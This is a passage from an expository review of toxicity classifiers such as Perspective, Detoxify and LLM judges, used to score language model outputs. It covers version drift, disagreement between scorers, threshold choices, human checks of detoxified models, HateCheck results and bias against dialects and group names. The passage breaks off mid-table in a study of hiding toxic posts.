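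### Which comparisons of methods held

Pozzobon and colleagues also re-scored published tests of methods for making GPT-2 less toxic. All the continuations came from the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts. One method, DExperts, steers GPT-2's choice of words with two other GPT-2 models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. Another, DAPT, trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. A third, UDDIA, adjusts the model while it generates text. UDDIA's developers scored their own method in late 2022 but took the other methods' scores from the older DExperts paper.

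Re-scoring UDDIA only months after publication lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 0.332 to 0.236. The other methods' scores fell too, so Pozzobon and colleagues rescaled the scores from 0 for the least toxic method to 1 for the most toxic. The rescaled scores of unmodified GPT-2 and DExperts did not change on any of the three measures, as expected if they remained the most and least toxic methods. The finding that DExperts makes GPT-2 less toxic therefore held.

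Comparisons between the methods in the middle were less reliable. DAPT moved towards the less toxic end by 0.15 to 0.28, depending on the measure. UDDIA hardly moved on two of the three measures but moved 0.11 towards the more toxic end on expected maximum toxicity, so part of its apparent advantage on that measure had come from the date of scoring.

### How well other classifiers agree with Perspective

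Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, present a method that makes a language model less toxic by turning down the neurons that respond to toxic text. They wanted a scorer that nobody could change during the project, so they looked for a public classifier to replace Perspective. They measured each candidate's agreement with Perspective by *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

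kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the two classifiers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own flag rate but flagged texts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Classifier | Training data | Texts flagged | Kappa with Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Jigsaw | 55.7% | – |
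| RoBERTa toxicity classifier | Jigsaw's three contests | 41.2% | 0.66 |
| Multilingual BERT | OLID, offensive language | 75.6% | 0.47 |
| Twitter RoBERTa | 13 datasets | 17.1% | 0.15 |
| DeBERTa | hate speech | 18.6% | 0.13 |
| BERT | MLMA, multilingual hate speech | 87.8% | 0.12 |
| BERT | Davidson et al., hate speech and offensive language | 37.5% | 0.09 |
| BERT | Founta et al., abusive tweets | 6.0% | 0.01 |

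The share of texts labeled toxic ranges from 6 to 88 percent depending on the classifier, so a toxicity percentage is close to meaningless without the classifier's name.

Kappa makes some of the disagreement look worse than it is, because it also depends on the flag rates. For Perspective and the RoBERTa classifier, chance agreement is 0.557 × 0.412 + 0.443 × 0.588, or about 0.49, so a kappa of 0.66 means they agree on about 83 percent of texts. The flag rates differ by 14.5 points, so Perspective alone must flag about 16 percent of the texts, and the RoBERTa classifier alone about 1 percent. The RoBERTa classifier therefore behaves much like Perspective with a higher threshold.

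The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the table. A classifier that flags 6 percent of texts cannot reach a kappa above about 0.10 with Perspective, which flags 55.7 percent, even if Perspective flags all of those texts too. Its low kappa is therefore poor evidence about whether the two rank texts differently. In addition, several of these classifiers were built to detect hate speech, which is a narrower category than toxicity.

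The RoBERTa classifier, which agrees best with Perspective, was also trained on Jigsaw's data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this agreement shows that the classifier reproduces Jigsaw's labelling scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity. Two scorers trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes, so their agreement on a ranking is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

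Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, scored 5 million American political tweets with Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool. Perspective's and Detoxify's scores had a correlation of 0.85. This is strong agreement about individual tweets, but two scorers can agree even more closely and still rank two language models differently. Here are invented scores for four outputs from each of two models:

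| | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model E, outputs 1 to 4 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.10, 0.88 | 0.06, 0.10, 0.20, 0.96 |
| Model F, outputs 1 to 4 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.14, 0.94 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.09, 0.90 |
| Model E, mean | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Model F, mean | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The correlation between the scorers across the eight outputs is 0.99, almost entirely because both score the two toxic outputs far above the other six. The difference between the models is much smaller than that gap, and the scorers measure it differently. Scorer 2 gives each of model E's outputs a slightly higher score than scorer 1 does, and each of model F's a slightly lower one. A stylistic habit of model E, such as slang, might be raising its scores on scorer 2.

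If the disagreements between two scorers were unrelated to which model wrote the text, they would largely cancel out over thousands of outputs, and a correlation of 0.85 would be good enough for comparing models. A correlation measured on tweets cannot show whether the disagreements depend on the model. A researcher can check by scoring the same models' outputs with both scorers and comparing the gap between the models under each.

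### A conclusion that depends on the labeller

Earlier researchers, mostly using Perspective, had reported that online conversations become more toxic as a thread of replies gets deeper. The October 2026 study *"You" Is Not Toxic* tested whether this well-known finding holds when the scorer changes. Yue and Vance used 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments that already had crowd ratings. Two language models labeled all the comments and five labeled only a sample, and the study compared their labels with the crowd's.

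The crowd's labels showed toxicity falling by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply, while labels from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, showed it rising by 0.93 points. In samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, the two sets of labels supported different conclusions about the trend 70 to 100 percent of the time.

Most of the false rise came from the word "you". Haiku flagged 12 percent of the non-toxic comments without "you" and 51 percent of those with four or more uses of it. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". People address each other more often deep in a thread, so Haiku's false alarms became more common with depth. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of about 60,000 comments, the false rise shrank by two thirds. Showing Haiku the comment being answered made the false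 rise larger.

Closer agreement with people did not guarantee a more accurate trend. In the same sample, Yue and Vance asked Haiku for ratings from 0 to 100 and set the cut-off so that it flagged as many comments as the crowd. They did the same for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using the probability it gave to a "toxic" answer. Haiku agreed more with the crowd (kappa 0.31, against 0.26 for Gemma), but its labels showed toxicity rising by 0.23 points per level, whereas Gemma's showed a fall of 0.22 and the crowd's a fall of 0.16. Yue and Vance also prove that a labeller's results could show any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level, even if it had a kappa of 0.9 and flagged exactly as many comments as the crowd.

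The same mathematics applies when comparing two language models instead of shallow and deep comments. Scoring errors can reverse the measured difference only if they are more common for one model than for the other; otherwise they just shrink it. The bias toward over-flagging "you" may not carry over, because Haiku did not show it in a set of conversations between people and chatbots. The study is strong evidence against judging a scorer by its overall agreement with people, but it doesn't show that any published ranking of chatbots is wrong.

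### Two models that swap places between 0.5 and 0.9

Even with one scorer and one version, the order can depend on the threshold. Suppose two models write 1,000 outputs each, and a scorer gives these results:

| | Scores 0.5 to 0.7 | Scores 0.7 to 0.9 | Scores 0.9 or more | Flag rate at 0.5 | Flag rate at 0.7 | Flag rate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 30 | 10 | 5 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
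| Model D | 5 | 7 | 18 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.8% |

Model C has 1.5 times as many flags as model D at a threshold of 0.5, but fewer than a third as many at 0.9. This could happen if model C often writes mildly rude remarks, while model D is rarely rude but swears heavily when it is. Readers could see the reversal in a plot of flag rates against the threshold, but not in a paper that gave only one flag rate.

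Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested several thresholds on real models in *BEAVER*. Their method, also called BEAVER, calculates limits on how likely a model is to give a flagged response by working through its most probable responses instead of drawing them at random. They made 300 prompts by combining toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts with instructions designed to provoke harmful answers. Detoxify flagged a response if the whole text, or any opening part of it, scored at least 0.5 for toxicity or severe toxicity. A prompt counted as risky if its flagged responses had a combined probability above 10 percent.

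| Model | Risky prompts | Safe prompts | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 |

At this threshold, both Qwen3 models are definitely less likely to be flagged on these prompts than the other three. Even if all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's undecided prompts turned out to be risky, its total would be 226, below the 262 already established for Qwen2.5-14B. The order of Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B is not settled, because depending on the undecided prompts, the true number of risky prompts could be anywhere from 262 to 300 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 281 to 299 for Gemma-3-12B.

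When Wadhwa and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, the two groups of models stayed separate, which is good evidence that the gap between them doesn't depend on the threshold. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-14B swapped ranks between 0.6 and 0.8, but the difference was a few prompts. Every result still comes from Detoxify, so the test could not reveal an error that Detoxify makes at all thresholds. The test also covers only hostile prompts and responses of up to 32 tokens.

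### Fixed, tuned and matched thresholds

Most researchers use a fixed threshold, usually 0.5, which anyone can apply without human labels. But the same threshold flags different texts when the scorer changes. At 0.5, the 2023 version of Perspective flagged about half as many prompts as the 2020 version. Two results at the same threshold are therefore comparable only if the scorer and its version are also the same.

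A researcher can instead have people label a sample of outputs and choose the threshold that best matches their labels. This threshold suits the texts being studied, but it can be imprecise when toxic texts are rare. If 7.6 percent of texts are toxic, as in the news comments that Yue and Vance used, a sample of 500 contains about 38 toxic ones. If the scorer detects 80 percent of toxic texts, an estimate of that rate from 38 examples has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so several thresholds may look equally good.

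Tuning the threshold also cannot fix a scorer that ranks the texts badly. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective against human incivility labels on tweets by members of the US Congress. No threshold gave an F1 score above 0.33. F1 combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. In the study of news comments, Haiku's false trend persisted even at the threshold that gave the highest kappa on 500 human labels.

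The third option is to match the threshold to prevalence, the share of texts that are toxic. The researcher estimates this share from human labels, then sets the threshold so that the scorer flags the same share. The number of false alarms then equals the number of missed toxic texts. This makes scorers easier to compare because it removes differences in how readily they flag texts. For example, Perspective and the RoBERTa classifier in the *Whispering Experts* comparison would probably agree more often if both flagged the same share.

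Setting the threshold so that the classifier flags as many outputs as people do balances its errors only over the whole collection, so the classifier can still rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose people call 40 of the 2,000 outputs from models C and D toxic, and a threshold of 0.7 also flags 40, with 15 from C and 25 from D. If the classifier misses mild rudeness from C and wrongly flags friendly swearing from D, people might have called 25 of C's outputs toxic and 15 of D's. The classifier would then rank D as more toxic, although people found more toxic outputs from C.

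Matching separately for each model would avoid this, but it would make the scorer redundant, because the researcher would need to know beforehand each model's prevalence, which the comparison is meant to find. It is therefore better to choose one threshold using labelled outputs from all the models and apply it to every model. The researcher can then check the result at higher and lower thresholds without rescoring the outputs.

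### Pinned scorers and the gaps that hold

A *pinned* scorer, an exact copy that never changes, solves the version problem. Anyone who downloads the same Detoxify weights and processes the logits the same way will get essentially the same score for a text in ten years. If Gehman and colleagues had been able to pin Perspective, GPT-3's figure would still be 0.75.

A scorer pinned to one version also keeps that version's mistakes. The 2020 version of Perspective would still score the Indonesian football club at 0.87, and it would not be updated for slurs that came into use later. Hartmann and colleagues accept that changes in slurs and coded language justified retraining Perspective, but object that Jigsaw did so without announcing it. A laboratory can keep the old scorer for comparisons over time and re-score all its stored outputs whenever it adopts a new one. For benchmarks such as HELM,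 Pozzobon and colleagues proposed re-scoring a fixed set of texts each time a model is added. If the scores for that set change, the benchmark's maintainers need to re-score every earlier model too.

Some findings hold up well under a change of scorer. Habibi and colleagues found that deleting tweets that score above 0.8 changes what the remaining tweets are about roughly as much as removing 4 of 67 topics would, and the overall conclusion was the same with Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's tool. The best-supported gaps between language models are the one between DExperts and unmodified GPT-2, which held when the version changed, and the one between the two Qwen3 models and the other three in BEAVER's test, which held when the threshold changed. Neither gap has been tested under all three kinds of change.

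No single cutoff determines how large a gap between two models must be for their ranking to be reliable, but the experiments give a rough idea. If the models were scored with different versions of Perspective, a difference of 0.13 in expected maximum toxicity may come entirely from the update. If they were scored with the same version, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in the share of outputs flagged as toxic in HELM is too small to rank them.

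In *Whispering Experts*, Suau and colleagues used the RoBERTa classifier to measure toxicity probability on toxic prompts. Six of their seven unmodified models scored between 0.737 and 0.751, so another scorer or sample of prompts could easily reorder those six. Their method lowered Mistral-7B's score from 0.738 to 0.486. Another scorer might show a larger or smaller drop, but it would need a strong bias towards one version of the model to reverse the result.

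## What people find when they read the scored outputs

Changing the scorer can show that a ranking is fragile, but someone has to read the texts to check whether the scores are right. On posts written by people, readers often agree with Perspective. In *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025), two raters used Perspective's definitions to judge Twitter posts from government-run influence campaigns. One agreed with Perspective on 90 percent of the posts and the other on 93 percent, and they agreed with each other on 90 percent. The published kappas imply that roughly half of these posts were toxic, a far higher share than in a current chatbot's output. On model output, agreement depends a good deal on what developers have already done to make the model less toxic.

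### A model detoxified in three ways

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested this at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. Their model had 1.4 billion parameters, was trained only on web pages and continued whatever text it was given, so the results are historical and don't describe today's chatbots. They tried three methods, alone and together.

The training filter removed every web page that Perspective scored above a cut-off, and the researchers trained the model on the rest. At the strictest cut-off, 0.05, only 22 percent of the pages remained. The output filter worked during generation, using a BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments to score each continuation. If a continuation didn't score below 0.01, the model generated another, up to four in total, and the filter kept the one with the lowest score. The third method, PPLM (plug-and-play language model), adjusts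 the model's internal state at each word to steer it away from text that a small classifier recognises as toxic.

By Perspective's scores, the methods worked extremely well. These are the toxicity probabilities, based on 25 continuations:

| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
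| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The scores were so low that Welbl and colleagues wondered whether further improvement would mean anything, so they asked people to read the output. They took 300 continuations from each version, up to 100 tokens long and cut at the end of a sentence. At least three raters, from a pool of 49, read each continuation with its prompt and judged whether the continuation added toxicity. Like Jigsaw's raters, they could answer "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" or "not toxic". The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers, counted both toxic answers as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and averaged the results. Because high-scoring texts were rare, the researchers included more of them than a random sample would contain and weighted the averages to compensate.

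Human raters confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity. Versions of the model with a lower average Perspective score nearly always had a lower average human score too. Perspective scores were enough to tell correctly whether the strongest treatment had made the model less toxic.

When strongly detoxified versions of the model produced continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found most of them harmless. In DeepMind's summary of the study, Welbl and colleagues report that human scores for these texts averaged near zero, while Perspective's average stayed at about 0.85. The version with all three detoxification methods contributed only three texts in this range, where the design called for about 45 from each of the others, so its own result is very weak evidence.

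Over the whole range of scores, agreement between human raters and Perspective fell with some methods but not with others. The rank correlation was 0.49 for the unmodified model, 0.30 with the strictest training filter and 0.17 with the output filter added. With PPLM added to both filters, it was 0.49 again. The raters agreed only moderately with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which limits how well any scorer could match them.

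### Why the remaining high scores are mostly mistakes

Detoxification removes the toxic text that classifiers recognise, and it removes much less of what they misread. Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs before and after treatment (the counts are invented):

| Kind of output | Share the scorer flags | Before: outputs | Before: flags | After: outputs | After: flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain abuse | 80% | 80 | 64 | 5 | 4 |
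| Veiled hostility | 10% | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless, with words typical of abuse | 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Other harmless text | 0% | 860 | 0 | 955 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 86 | 1,000 | 16 |

Before treatment, 66 of the 86 flags are correct, compared with 6 of 16 afterwards. The scorer also catches a smaller share of the toxic outputs, 6 of 25 instead of 66 of 100. It scores each kind of text exactly as it did before, but the mix of texts has changed. The flag rate falls by 81 percent and the number of toxic outputs by 75 percent, so the improvement is real, but the flag rate slightly overstates it.

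The false alarms that Welbl and colleagues published from their filtered model include a review of a music program called "Idiot B+", which scored 0.81, and a description of a beer, which scored 0.90. The program's name probably explains its score, but nothing in the beer description explains the 0.90. The researchers scored each prompt and continuation together when they sorted texts for reading, so some of the strangest cases may be due to a toxic prompt that the published list leaves out.

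*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) found the same pattern with another classifier. It examines methods that change selected weights in a model to stop it from giving unsafe answers. Two annotators read the responses of Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, before and after such an edit. In English, the study's safety classifier counted 84 unsafe responses before the edit, and the annotators counted 88. After the edit, the classifier counted 7 and the annotators 3, so at least four of the classifier's seven flags were wrong. The classifier and the annotators agreed on 96 percent of responses before the edit and still did afterward, because nearly all the edited model's responses were safe and easy to classify. The classifier's errors made the method look slightly less effective than it was, with unsafe responses falling by 92 percent instead of 97. The counts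 are small, and the classifier was neither Detoxify nor Perspective.

### One tool as both filter and grader

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective to score all of their models and to filter the training data for some of them. They chose it as the training filter because it most closely matched the automatic evaluation. For the output filter they used the BERT classifier instead, to avoid filtering and scoring with the same tool, though that classifier was also trained on Jigsaw's data.

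Their correlations allow a rough test of whether a tool becomes a worse grader of text it has filtered:

| Version of the model | Tool that filtered | Perspective's correlation with people | BERT's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | none | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | Perspective | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | BERT | 0.35 | 0.62 |

In the second row, where Perspective had filtered the data, its agreement with people fell while BERT's hardly changed, which fits the worry about circular grading. In the third row, Perspective's agreement fell even though BERT did the filtering, which doesn't fit that worry. With 300 texts per version, differences below about 0.15 could be chance, so the table is stronger evidence that Perspective was less accurate on detoxified text than that circular grading was the cause.

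The stronger objection to circular grading concerns texts that the filter wrongly removed. If the filter removes a harmless page about gay parents because Perspective scored it at 0.3, for example, the model never learns from it but can still score well by avoiding the subject. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind filtered training data with Perspective and that Cohere used a related method, so the problem extends beyond experiments. They also describe projects that used Perspective to label training data for new classifiers and then as the standard for testing them.

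Shao and colleagues' text-rewriting method uses this arrangement with Detoxify, and newer work repeats it with other scorers. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to recognise when a question really does depend on differences between groups, such as rates of a hereditary disease. It replaces harmful explanations in the training data, and accepts a replacement only if a toxicity classifier scores it lower. The finished model's median toxicity score is 0.000035, against 0.000038 for the original model. Pan and colleagues are right not to rely on this figure alone, because the selection rule favours a lower score and nobody could notice a difference in toxicity this small.

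### What the filter cost

Welbl and colleagues measured the damage from filtering by *loss*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With the strictest training filter, loss rose by 7 percent on pages that Perspective scored below 0.1 and by 34 percent on pages scoring 0.5 or more. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. Raters still found its writing about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

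Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. The unmodified model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more on sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unmodified model had predicted best. The loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in the English typical of white users, although the unmodified model was already worse at predicting the African-American English tweets.

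A low loss doesn't rule out this kind of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it adds at most −ln(ε)/n to the loss per token on a text of n tokens. Suppose a filter rejects every text about actresses 99.99 percent of the time. The loss on a 500-token article about an actress would rise by at most 9.2/500, or about 0.02 per token, which is hardly noticeable, yet the model would almost never produce such an article.

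### HateCheck

Researchers can find out which kinds of text a scorer gets wrong by writing short test sentences for one suspected weakness at a time. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and settled on 29 tests with 3,728 sentences. Many of the harmless sentences differ from a hateful one by only a few words, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers removed any that fewer than four labelled as intended.

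They tested Perspective in December 2020, two BERT models trained on different sets of tweets, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. These are the percentages of sentences that each classified correctly on some of the tests:

| Test | Correct label | Perspective | BERT, first set | BERT, second set | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing without hate | not hateful | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
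| Neutral mention of a group | not hateful | 84.1 | 20.6 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| Praise of a group | not hateful | 54.0 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 100.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | not hateful | 28.4 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 18.5 |
| Objecting to hate by quoting it | not hateful | 15.6 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 79.8 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | not hateful | 3.8 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 96.2 |
| Direct threats | hateful | 100.0 | 87.2 | 75.9 | 4.5 |
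| Implicit insults ("[group] belong in a zoo") | hateful | 85.0 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 0.0 |
| Letters replaced by digits | hateful | 68.2 | 48.0 | 43.9 | 16.2 |
| All harmless sentences | not hateful | 48.2 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 86.6 |
| All hateful sentences | hateful | 89.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 9.0 |

Perspective did best overall, with 76.6 percent correct, but a program that called every sentence hateful would get 68.8 percent. SiftNinja scored high on harmless sentences because it flagged almost nothing.

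Röttger and colleagues used Perspective's "identity attack" score, with a threshold of 0.5, instead of its toxicity score, and they did not test Detoxify. Some of HateCheck's labels would be wrong for a toxicity score. "I will hurt you" counts as not hateful because it names no protected group, but most people would call it toxic. The results are good evidence that hostile phrases raised Perspective's scores largely regardless of the words around them. They cannot show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult sentences.

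### Harmless texts with high scores

The most familiar false alarm is swearing without an attack. Examples include Detoxify's high scores for the "stupid essay" and for a football fan's rant about a losing team. Perspective classified 98 percent of the harmless swearing in HateCheck correctly, but that test used its identity-attack score, which, unlike a toxicity score, is supposed to ignore swearing.

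Quoted speech and fiction cause similar errors, as with the fictional murder announcement that Detoxify scored close to 1. But people are also unsure how to rate such texts. Welbl and colleagues' raters found the instructions ambiguous on quotations, sarcasm, news about war and crime, and rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis. On one bitter remark about lenient sentences for rape, three raters chose "not toxic", three "not sure" and one "very toxic", so a score of 0.5 would be hard to call a mistake.

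The scorer's error is clearer with *counterspeech*, meaning replies that object to hate. Perspective misclassified about five in six of the HateCheck sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) reports the same problem with counterspeech on Reddit, which got high toxicity scores. Its solution was to delete the quoted passages, replace common slurs with "person" and score the replies again. Anyone evaluating a chatbot could do the same, since chatbots often repeat a user's insult while declining to endorse it.

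Names of groups also raise scores. In Welbl and colleagues' unmodified model, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7 percent of all continuations and 4.1 percent of those scoring above 0.5. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2 percent of those scoring above 0.5. One text recommending a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break" scored 0.80. One of the researchers read 50 of these high-scoring texts and judged 32 percent to be false alarms, 34 percent unclear and 34 percent toxic.

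Dialect has a similar effect. Perspective scored 27.9 percent of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of tweets in white-aligned English. That gap alone doesn't prove an error, because nobody rated these tweets. Welbl and colleagues then used tweets in both dialects as prompts. The unmodified model's toxicity probability was 0.72 after African-American English and 0.59 after white-aligned English. People who read 100 continuations for each dialect found almost no difference, with average scores of 0.11 and 0.10. This suggests that much of the gap came from how Perspective scores dialect, but the human averages have standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02, so the raters could have missed a real difference of several hundredths.

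Reclaimed slurs are a harder case because the right label depends on who is writing. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 tweets by non-binary users, inserted different slurs into each, and asked six transgender and non-binary annotators to judge the results. The annotators considered 15.5 percent harmful if the writer belonged to the group that the slur names, and 82.4 percent if the writer was an outsider. On posts whose wording made clear that the writer was a member, Detoxify's precision was 0.04, meaning about one flag in 25 was right, and Perspective's was 0.08.

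Dorn and colleagues chose the original tweets because Detoxify scored them as highly toxic, which made low precision for Detoxify almost certain. Perspective's result is fairer but not independent, since both scorers were trained on Jigsaw's data. *SLAyiNG* (2025) reports that Detoxify does better on queer slang in general. Part of that improvement may come from the test set, in which half of the 790 examples were harmful.

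Reclaimed slurs probably matter less when grading language models than when moderating people. A model doesn't belong to any group that could reclaim a slur, and Welbl and colleagues considered it unsafe for generated text to use such words. Reclaimed slurs still matter when a model writes dialogue for a character, translates a post or summarises a conversation. Testing how classifiers handle them is also hard outside English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the tests to ten languages, leaves them out because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

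### Hostile texts with low scores

Readers who check only the flagged texts will find false alarms but no misses. To find misses, they also have to read texts with low scores, which is tedious when nearly all of them are harmless.

Detoxify gives veiled threats very low scores. Perspective classified 85 percent of HateCheck's implicit insults correctly, which is better than its reputation suggests, but insults such as saying that a group belongs in a zoo aren't very subtle. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective systematically missed hate that readers can recognise only with background knowledge, and detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. Scores can also depend on language. In one of their examples, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

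Stereotypes and polite contempt may be the most relevant things that classifiers miss in chatbot output, since chatbots rarely swear at anyone. For example, Pan and colleagues describe a model that correctly answers that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education, but adds that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. That claim contains no insults or rude words, so a classifier trained on abusive comments has little to detect.

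They found many explanations of this general type after the first stage of their training. A language model judge rated 435 of 1,624 explanations worse than the original model's, while the median toxicity score rose only slightly, from 0.000038 to 0.000041. Its verdict matched the joint verdict of two human annotators in 82.5 percent of 200 checked cases.

This count is weaker evidence of missed hostility than it appears, because Pan and colleagues define harm broadly. One case they label "severe" is a bland remark that answering a question about asylum requires knowing how much persecution each religious group faces. The model lost points for leaving out a warning that the original included. Many readers would call the remark harmless, in which case a low toxicity score would be correct.

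### How style affects the scores of harmless answers

When none of the compared models writes anything toxic, their ranking can depend on style alone. In *TriEval*, four models received 30 requests for insults, threats and other abuse, and refused them all. The scorer was Claude Haiku, a language model, and it was also one of the four models under test. These were the average toxicity scores:

| Model | Average score |
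|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.050 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.060 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.060 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.085 |

*TriEval* attributes the models' ranking to the wording and length of their refusals. Claude Haiku's were short and firm, and Mistral's were long and apologetic. By this account, shorter refusals rank better, though length has nothing to do with toxicity in Jigsaw's sense.

The published code suggests that the ranking may depend mostly on which models happened to use certain phrases. The code gives a fixed score of 0.05 to any reply that contains one of ten expressions, such as "I can't", "I'm sorry" or "harmful", and sends only the other replies to the judge. A long apology that includes "I'm sorry" therefore gets the same score as a short one. If the judge's answer contains no readable number, the code enters 0.1. Mistral's average could come from three unrecognised refusals with scores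 of 0.4, and Llama's from a single one at 0.35.

Language models can score toxicity reasonably well when the texts differ widely. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), scores from two models correlated with human ratings at 0.77 and 0.72. Refusals contain almost no toxicity, so the scorer's biases affect the results more. All seven language models in *"You" Is Not Toxic* over-flagged the word "you", which is common in refusals that offer the user advice. This bias may not have affected *TriEval*, since Haiku did not show it in conversations with chatbots.

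Refusals can also distort a comparison with a model that answers. Pan and colleagues gave their original and retrained models the HateCheck sentences as prompts. The original model refused 31.5 percent of them, and the retrained model refused none. A hate-speech classifier scored the retrained model 61.9 percent higher across all the prompts (0.068 against 0.042), but only 4.6 percent higher on the 2,554 prompts that the original model had also answered. A separate toxicity classifier gave the retrained model lower scores on both sets of prompts. Comparing only the prompts that both models answer removes the effect of refusals, but it also leaves out the prompts on which refusing may have been the better response.

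## Whether toxicity scores track harm to people

Someone who reads a chatbot's output can judge whether a classifier flagged it fairly, but that judgment doesn't show whether the text would hurt anyone. A researcher who uses toxicity scores to measure harm assumes that the scores match what raters would say, that ordinary readers react to a text as raters expect, and that this reaction harms them, for example by causing distress or making them afraid to speak up.

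Researchers have often compared toxicity scores with raters' judgements, and the two agree well on some texts and poorly on others. There is much less evidence about readers' reactions, and very little about injury. The most direct evidence comes from social media posts, so applying it to chatbots requires assuming that the findings also hold for chatbot text.

### Why the definition mentions leaving a discussion

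*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective's definition of toxicity to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the video game world. The developers concluded that abuse stops people from expressing themselves or makes them give up on conversations. They also cited a Pew survey in which 27 percent of American internet users had chosen not to post something after seeing someone harassed.

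Leaving a discussion was therefore a sign of real harm, because abuse was silencing people. It works badly as a general test of harm, because people also leave discussions that bore them and stay for quarrels that upset them. Hartmann and colleagues add that the same comment can repel some readers and draw in others. They cite one study in which hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of sharing on Facebook and Twitter, and another in which toxic Twitter conversations were larger and had longer chains of replies than others. Neither finding proves that toxicity attracts people, since a controversial topic could produce both rudeness and replies.

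The definition can also mislead researchers about what the raters did. *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025), a study of climate posts, uses Perspective on the grounds that its definition "maps directly onto the disengaging effects of incivility". But the raters only guessed whether a comment would make people leave, without seeing whether anyone did. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the rating instructions also let them call a comment toxic for rudeness alone.

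### Six weeks without toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used Detoxify to study people's behaviour in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads aimed at Americans, to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it hid from 391 randomly chosen participants every English post or comment that Detoxify's original model scored above 0.3, while the other 351 saw everything. The extension typically hid a post within half a second, and the recruitment material did not mention toxicity.

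It hid 6.6 percent of the content the sites tried to show, and the average toxicity score of what people saw was 73 percent lower than in the other group. These are the average effects per day:

| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9%) | no clear change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
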